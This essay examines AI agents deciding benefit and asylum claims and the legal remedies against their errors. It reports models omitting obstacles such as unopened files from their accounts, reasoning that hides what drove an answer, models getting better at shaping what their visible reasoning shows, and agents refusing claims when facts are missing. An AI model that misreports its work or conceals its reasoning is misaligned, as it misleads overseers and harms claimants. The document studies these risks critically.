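Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarized asylum interviews for officials deciding claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. A missing reference is less serious than a false statement, and newer models would probably do better.

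In that pilot, people could catch a bad summary before anyone used it, but an agent may rely on its own summary in every later step. Suppose an asylum seeker says that the police detained him in 2019 and 2021, and the agent's summary mentions only 2019. The agent then reads his brother's statement about the 2021 detention, notes a contradiction that exists only because of its own omission, and drafts a refusal on the ground that the applicant is not credible.

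Small error rates add up over several steps. If an agent takes five steps and gets each right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). An agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which would raise that figure. But if an early summary is wrong, the later steps will be consistent with it, so the mistake may be hard to spot in the final draft.

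The German ministry describes its most autonomous systems as "self-healing", meaning they can detect a technical problem, work around it and still reach their goal. This is useful when a program fails to open a file and the agent finds another copy, but dangerous if the agent carries on without the file and does not report it.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

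The tests did not involve benefit claims, but the consequences for claimants are easy to see. If the woman's payslip will not open and the agent writes only that it found no evidence that her job had ended, the official will think she failed to prove her case. A technical fault will then have shifted the burden of proof onto her. Anyone who checked the list of tool calls would still find the failed attempt to open the file.

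### Written reasoning may not show what drove the result

Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation does not necessarily reflect the basis of its answer, even when it sounds authoritative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agencies may treat this text as the reasons for the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a model had evidently used a hint, one of Anthropic's models mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so 39 percent of the time. An agent might similarly refuse an applicant partly because of her foreign name but cite only her bank statements in the written decision.

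In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still considers visible reasoning valuable because other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

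Human officials' written reasons can be just as incomplete, and in some appeals this does not matter. A tribunal conducting merits review can decide whether the evidence proves the debt, whatever led the agent to claim it. What caused the decision matters much more if the woman alleges discrimination, or if a court on judicial review must decide whether the agency considered something it should have ignored. In those cases, the model's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, even if it is plausible.

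### The model may be gone before the appeal

OpenAI's comparison also shows why a newer model cannot stand in for the one that made a decision. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but it was more likely to leave out certain obstacles. If an agency decided a case with one model and reran it with the other, the second result would not show whether the original process was sound or where it went wrong.

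Appeals can easily outlast a model, especially when an agency reopens old claims, as the Dutch tax office and Michigan did. When an agency rents a model, the provider decides when to retire it. A contract could require the provider to keep it available, though doing so for a few appeals might be expensive.

An agency can keep its own copy of a model that anyone can download. The BMDS plans model versioning for SPARK, which is open-source software. But the ministry notes that running powerful open models locally requires dedicated high-end hardware, which a small municipality probably could not afford on its own.

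Losing the model matters less if the rest of the record survives. A tribunal can still see that the agent looked up the wrong person or left a sentence out of a letter, though it cannot test what the agent would have done if that sentence had been there. For the woman with the $600 debt, the record of what the agent did would usually be enough.

### Few tests resemble the work

The Home Office pilot tested summaries, which are only one step in a case, and there is little public evidence on how agents handle whole cases. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, no current evaluation accurately measures how well agents perform administrative tasks. An agent may do one task very well and fail at another that looks similar, so results from programming or general knowledge tests are a poor guide to administrative work. There also seem to be no published figures on how often an agent reaches the same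 result when it decides the same benefit or asylum case repeatedly.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), a study of child welfare in Canada, comes closer to real casework, though it did not test an agent. The team worked with a large agency that worried it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used language tools, including the model Llama 3.1, to compare caseworkers' notes with the goals in each family's plan, such as a father learning to control his anger. They also labeled notes by hand to check the model's answers.

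The tools could indicate whether a case was progressing or had gone off course, but they missed developments that only a trained social worker would recognize. Staff most wanted help detecting those developments. Moon and colleagues conclude that language models cannot and should not replace caseworkers' decisions. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the study does not show what current models cannot do. Moon and colleagues' argument that such decisions depend on context and interpretation is unaffected by the model's age.

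New York City launched its MyCity chatbot to help business owners follow the rules, but its answers included the false claim that employers could legally take a share of their workers' tips. The city had relied on a general-purpose model without testing it enough on local law.

An agency could run a much better test by taking 300 of its own closed cases whose correct outcome is known, removing the decisions and having the agent decide each case. If the agent made no mistakes, the agency could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below about 1 percent, because an agent with a 1 percent error rate would get all 300 right only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, up to about 1,000 of every 100,000 decisions could be wrong. The test would also have to include cases where people replied late, sent confusing papers or did not reply at all, because earlier systems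 got those cases wrong.

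## Which remedies work against AI agents

Ruth, an invented claimant, has multiple sclerosis and receives $1,000 a month in disability benefit. The benefit is for people who cannot walk 50 meters on most days. Ruth can walk that far about one day in three. One night an AI agent reviews her case, concludes from three documents that she has recovered, and stops the payment without any official looking at the decision.

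| Document | What the agent took from it | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | She pays for a gym every month | She uses the pool for exercises her physiotherapist prescribed |
| Medical file | In March she walked into a clinic unaided | In June another hospital treated her for a relapse, but its letter would not open |
| Call summary | She walks to the corner shop every day | She had said that she does this in good weeks |

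Another language model wrote the summary after Ruth called about a change of address. The agency deletes its call recordings after 90 days. None of the three documents shows how often she can walk 50 meters.

### Notice that names the phone call

With adequate notice, Ruth would know that the agency thinks she can walk 50 meters on most days, and that it relies on the gym payments, the clinic visit and the call about her address. She could then answer each point. If the agency wrote only that her condition had improved, she would not guess that the call had counted against her.

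The requirement to give reasons carries over from *Goldberg* unchanged, and an agent makes it easier to meet. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI can give people individual reasons and bring out the assumptions behind a decision. A busy official is more likely to send a standard paragraph.

The agency would have to add to the notice a list of what the agent looked for but didn't get. A line about the unopened June letter would probably help Ruth more than the rest of the notice, because she could send a copy the same day. The agency should also compile the notice from the stored record of the agent's searches and documents, since a model's account of its reasons may omit what drove the result. The notice also has to arrive before the payment stops, and better wording can't ensure that.

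### Proof before the payment stops

If the agency bears the burden of proof, it must show that Ruth can probably walk 50 meters on most days. It cannot show this with these documents, so the payment continues.

A rule that the agency must prove its case doesn't depend on how the system works. It would have protected a sub-postmaster from Horizon's figures and Deanna Amato from averaged income. A judge can apply it without understanding language models, rerunning the agent or finding the version that made the decision. The rule also protects people who never reply. It seems the easiest remedy to apply across different systems. Its weakness is that an agent that judges the evidence also decides, in effect, whether the agency has met its burden.

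Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested how well AI systems recognize that they lack the evidence to decide. Colorado's labor department gave the researchers its staff training guide, and they wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits. In 56 percent of the questions, they withheld one to four decisive facts, so the right answer was that nobody could decide yet. All the systems received the same statutes and guidance.

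| System | Correct on complete cases | Correct on cases with facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2 with instructions to hold back | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist method | 89% | 89% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Such a system puts the burden of proof on the claimant, regardless of the law. Detailed instructions to withhold judgment made GPT 5.2 much more careful, but it then also failed to decide many clear cases.

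The checklist method uses three software agents running on the same model. The first lists what the law requires, the second marks each item as satisfied or unaddressed, and the third reviews that assessment and can overrule it. The system decides only if no critical item is missing. Even at 89 percent accuracy, it would wrongly decide about 1,100 of every 10,000 cases that lacked a decisive fact. Afane and colleagues created the gaps in the test cases themselves, and real files are messier. The models tested were no longer the best available by December 2026, and newer ones may more readily decline to decide when a fact is missing. An agency could check this by giving them the same questions.

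The checklist might well have saved Ruth's payment, because its instructions require the evidence to establish frequency. But after a finding of "inconclusive", who bears the burden depends on what the agency does next. The agency bears it if it keeps paying while it looks for the missing fact, but Ruth bears it if the agency suspends her payments until she sends proof.

The agency's burden of proof is harder to maintain when the agent also gathers the evidence. The checklist method accepts any stated fact that no other stated fact contradicts. The June letter never opened, so if the agent had written "claimant walks 200 meters every day" in the call summary, the method would probably have marked the item as satisfied, and the agency would have met its burden with its own software's statement.

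To prevent this, the law would have to require proof from original documents, not from an agent's summaries of them. The agency should also have to show that it looked for evidence in Ruth's favor, and a failed search should never count against her. Someone who did not build the file should decide whether it is sufficient, much as *Goldberg* barred an official from reviewing his own decision. Separating roles helped even among the software agents, where accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89 to 70 percent when Afane and colleagues merged the second and third roles.

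American law already puts a related burden on agencies that use mathematical models to write rules. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, they have an "affirmative burden" to explain a model's assumptions and must defend any part that someone challenges. The blog argues that an agency using a language model in rulemaking must likewise explain how it chose, prompted and validated the model. Different rules govern decisions about individuals, but the argument is at least as good there, because the agency, unlike Ruth, chose the AI agent and can test it.

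### Payment while she appeals

With continued payment, Ruth would keep receiving her $1,000 every month until an independent body decides her appeal, so she could pay her rent. This remedy works even if the notice was vague and the record is gone.

She could not count on American constitutional law for this, because Eldridge lost on the same point in *Mathews*. She could argue that the evidence in cases like his came mostly from doctors, while the agent relied largely on gym payments and a summary of a phone call.

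The cost depends largely on how long appeals take. Suppose 1,000 people in her position appeal, each appeal takes eight months, and 400 succeed. During the appeals, the agency pays $4.8 million to the 600 who lose, and may recover little of it. The 400 who win receive $3.2 million they were owed without having to wait for a decision. If the agency decided appeals in two months, it would pay the 600 who lose only $1.2 million, so hiring more hearing officers could pay for itself.

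If an agent handles the payments, a court order to continue them should also bar the agent from acting on the disputed ground. Otherwise it may read the same documents the next night and stop the payment again. The order should also require the agency to trace which other systems received the word "recovered", because another agent may have read it and canceled her parking permit. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the British regulator's January 2026 report on agents, warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which a plausible but false statement spreads through databases, other agents and later stages of a decision.

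### A reviewer who can look outside the file

Human review would require an official with the power to restore Ruth's payment to examine her case. This remedy needs adapting for AI agents, because the agent chose what went into the file. An official could read every page and still not learn about the June relapse. She would need to see the failed attempt to open the letter, be able to request the letter from the hospital, and have time to ring Ruth. It would also help if she recorded her own view of the original documents before seeing the agent's conclusion, because people readily leave a harsh result in place when they think it came from an AI.

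In Britain, Ruth could lose some of her rights if an official is involved before the decision is made. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the safeguards for automated decisions don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them.

Huq would fill the gap with a duty from the 1970s *Tameside* case, in which Lord Diplock asked whether a minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had ordered a local council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

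For Ruth, the right question is how often she can walk 50 meters, not whether she has improved since last year, and reasonable steps would surely include reading the June letter. Huq argues that an authority that relies heavily on an AI system should also check whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would be useful, but courts enforce the duty only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An official who had read the agent's file and a favorable test report might well meet that standard. The administrative law scholar Paul Craig questions whether the standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes.

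Requiring officials to review every use of AI would waste their scarce time. Martin, Surani and colleagues argue in *The Spectrum of AI Integration* against granting the same rights, including human review, for every use of AI in benefit decisions, because the procedure should match the risk. An official hardly needs to review an agent's update to Ruth's address, but should review a decision to end her main income.

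### The recording behind the summary

Access to evidence matters to Ruth mainly because of the phone call. She remembers saying "in good weeks", but the summary omits it and the recording no longer exists. A right to see her file would let her read the sentence she disputes but not disprove it. Ordinary disclosure rules therefore only partly work against AI agents. An agency that uses them would also have to keep the material behind each summary until the time for appeals has passed. If it fails to, a tribunal should give the summary no weight against her.

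An AI system's records sometimes contain evidence that an official would not otherwise put in writing. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used ChatGPT when it canceled grants. A court later held that canceling grants over disfavored ideas, or because they mentioned a group such as a particular race or gender, violated the Constitution. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* reports that the ChatGPT conversations made the discriminatory motive clear. The user had explicitly asked the chatbot to discriminate, and its output described one project as "Black-led". The government argued unsuccessfully that the exchange had merely provided context.

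If someone had instructed Ruth's agent to look for reasons to end payments, the stored instructions would show it. Officials who have read about the DOGE case may prefer to store less, so a duty to keep records needs a penalty for breaking it.

### An audit that looks at people like Ruth

Ruth cannot find out alone whether the agent misjudges everyone whose illness comes and goes. An audit could, but only if the auditors look for it. Suppose 5 percent of claimants have an illness like hers, and the agent is wrong about 30 percent of them but only 0.5 percent of everyone else. The overall error rate is

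0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2%

The agency could truthfully report that the agent was right 98 percent of the time. A random sample of 300 cases would include about 15 people like Ruth, and the agent would have gotten four or five of their cases wrong. Reviewers would see the pattern only if they sorted the results by illness.

An audit of a rules engine remains valid until somebody changes the rules, the law or the data, but an audit of an agent can become outdated overnight if the supplier replaces the agent's model. Caputo makes two proposals that suit Ruth's case. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He would also define which updates change a system so much that they amount to amending the rule it applies and therefore require a new procedure.

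His third proposal, "deference to audit", is riskier for claimants. Instead of deferring to an agency's expertise, courts would focus on checking that it had audited its AI against set standards. The judge in Ruth's appeal might then rely on the 98 percent figure, which does not describe people like her. An audit can support the agency's choice of system, but the agency should still have to prove that Ruth has recovered.

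Auditors should also test the agent together with the officials who use it. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial of an expert system on the IRS's telephone help line. Preliminary results suggested that the system raised the accuracy of answers by 21 percentage points. Government auditors then found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS had done more testing.

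### Who pays for the missed rent

If Ruth wins her appeal, she receives back pay for the benefit she missed. Damages would compensate her for the consequences, such as losing her apartment. She cannot sue the agent because it has no legal personality, and the people involved can blame one another or the agent's unpredictability.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's observable behavior as evidence of human fault. The goal the system pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The court would then trace how the developer, the organization using the system and others contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among them. In Ruth's case, the agent was able to end someone's income after failing to open a medical letter, which suggests that whoever configured it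 was careless.

This could help in a dispute among several companies, but Ruth should not need it against a public agency. A legislature could make the agency responsible for its AI agent as it would be for a clerk, and require it to pay a fixed amount for every month it wrongly withheld a benefit. The agency could then try to recover the money from its supplier. Without such a law, Ruth would face the same obstacles as Michigan's claimants, who ran into officials' immunity in one court and waited over eight years for a settlement in another.

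### What the ICO settled and left open

In the ICO's view, agents are not legal entities, even if organizations try to blame them for errors, and an organization remains responsible for how its agent uses personal data. The organization must tell people about important automated decisions, let them contest those decisions, and let them ask for a human to intervene. All of this would apply to Ruth's case in Britain.

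The regulator, however, doubts whether organizations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may need supervisor agents. Ruth would then depend on one AI system to detect another's mistake.

Errors may also become harder to trace. In the ICO's example, a lettings company's agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. Existing systems may use only sources the company has approved, but a future agent could search a vast number of data sets and draw inferences from them, making the original error hard to find or correct. The ICO adds that people may have fewer chances to intervene meaningfully because agents take so many steps. It left detailed expectations to a later code of practice. Benefits law, rather than data protection law, determines who must prove that Ruth has recovered.

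### Overloaded officials and uncorrected errors

Ruth might not have fared better with a human official. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023, American agencies handled nearly half of food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Missouri refused people food assistance for missing interviews that its understaffed offices had made almost impossible to schedule, and a federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance. Ho and colleagues argue that an AI tool that looks worrying in theory may be more accurate and fair than overwhelmed adjudicators. Caputo adds that AI can decide more consistently, and that one correction to a system can apply to every case.

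The evidence on consistency is mixed. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares language models' decisions on disability certification with those of human experts, who granted it slightly more often. Neither group's decisions reliably matched its own assessments of how well the person functioned. The models scored much higher on a measure of intellectual humility, but this did not make their decisions more consistent. Applying a rule consistently is also of limited value if the rule is wrong, as Robodebt showed.

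American courts strike down agency action under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which requires reasoned decisions. An AI agent's fluent explanation could satisfy a court without being the basis of the decision. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) observes that scholars writing about the test's difficulties have assumed that the decision-makers are human.

Ho and colleagues also doubt that individual appeals do much to improve the accuracy of a whole system. They note that the federal litigation over MiDAS was largely about the wording of notices and barely addressed the program's design or supervision. Carney makes much the same criticism of the reforms after Robodebt.

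Suppose Ruth sends the June letter to a tribunal and wins. The agent may have stopped payments to 500 other people after failing to open their medical letters. The agency should have to look for them, but her win does not oblige it to. With paper files the search might take months, but with a complete decision record the agency would need only an afternoon to find every failed attempt to open a document. Such a search would make an individual appeal much more valuable than it was under Robodebt.

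Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure error rates before and after they introduce AI, with more effort when the stakes are higher. They concede that requiring these tests only for AI could protect bad human systems from comparison. The fair approach is to test both human and AI systems, since a court applying *Mathews* needs the error rates of both the existing procedure and the new one.

### Appeals written by AI

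Ruth could paste a specific notice into a chatbot and have a competent appeal within minutes. Many people already seem to be doing something similar. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Scottish Legal News, in *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, reports that the backlog of individual claims against employers grew by 55 percent in a year, to 64,000.

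Applications for judicial review are also rising in England and Wales. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the year's total would be 5,260, which is 44 percent more than the 3,647 in 2025. (They report 36 percent, which does not match their own counts.) The judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson do not settle on a cause, but they say an AI effect would be striking because a judicial review is harder to start than an ordinary complaint.

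An increase in appeals does not necessarily mean the appeals are better. Schmitz and colleagues attribute 87 percent of their suspected cases to easily produced, legally sophisticated text, and some submissions to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. But they found no evidence that claimants in those courts had become more likely to win.

False evidence is a more serious problem than long letters. The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals in Britain, warned that AI-generated material could pose "an existential threat" to the integrity of the system (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). In Brazil, people have tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. An agency that fears forgery may refuse to accept Ruth's copy of the June letter until she proves it genuine, which would put the burden back on her.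 It could instead request the letter directly from the hospital.

A surge in appeals also makes it more expensive to keep paying people while they appeal. Suppose an agency stops 10,000 payments a year and chatbots raise the number of appeals from 700 to 3,500, while the tribunal can decide 1,000 a year. The last person to appeal that year waits two and a half years, during which the agency would pay her $30,000. Governments will be tempted to end payments during appeals or charge a fee to appeal. They had added obstacles of some kind in 17 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and had introduced their own AI tools in 25 percent. If an agency had to prove that each recovery was justified before acting, it would stop fewer payments, and people would have fewer decisions to appeal.

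### The same agent at an insurance company

Now suppose Ruth's $1,000 comes from a private insurer, which uses the same agent and documents. *Goldberg* no longer helps her, because constitutional due process generally binds only the government. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two sides of this problem: governments delegate decisions to companies that design code, while other companies hold significant power that government does not regulate.

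Data protection law applies to the insurer as well as the agency. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cautions that the European right to challenge automated decisions covers very few of them. Ruth could still ask the insurer whether it is processing her data, why, where the data came from, and the logic behind any automated decision. Learning the source would help her most, because it would lead her to the call summary. In Britain, the insurer would also have the duties the ICO describes. Laws against disability discrimination may apply too, though she would have to show more than a mistake.

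In the United States, ERISA, a 1974 federal law on employee benefits, usually applies if a private employer arranged the insurance. It requires the insurer to give specific written reasons for denying a claim and to offer a full and fair review. However, the review usually begins inside the organization that saves money if Ruth loses.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that private companies have a structurally separate appeal unit, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. The outside body would have jurisdiction whether or not the company agreed, and nobody could take away the reviewers' right to see the record. Ruth could then have someone independent consider the failed attempt to open the June letter. The insurer could still withhold the $1,000 a month until that person decided, unless her policy or a national law provided otherwise.
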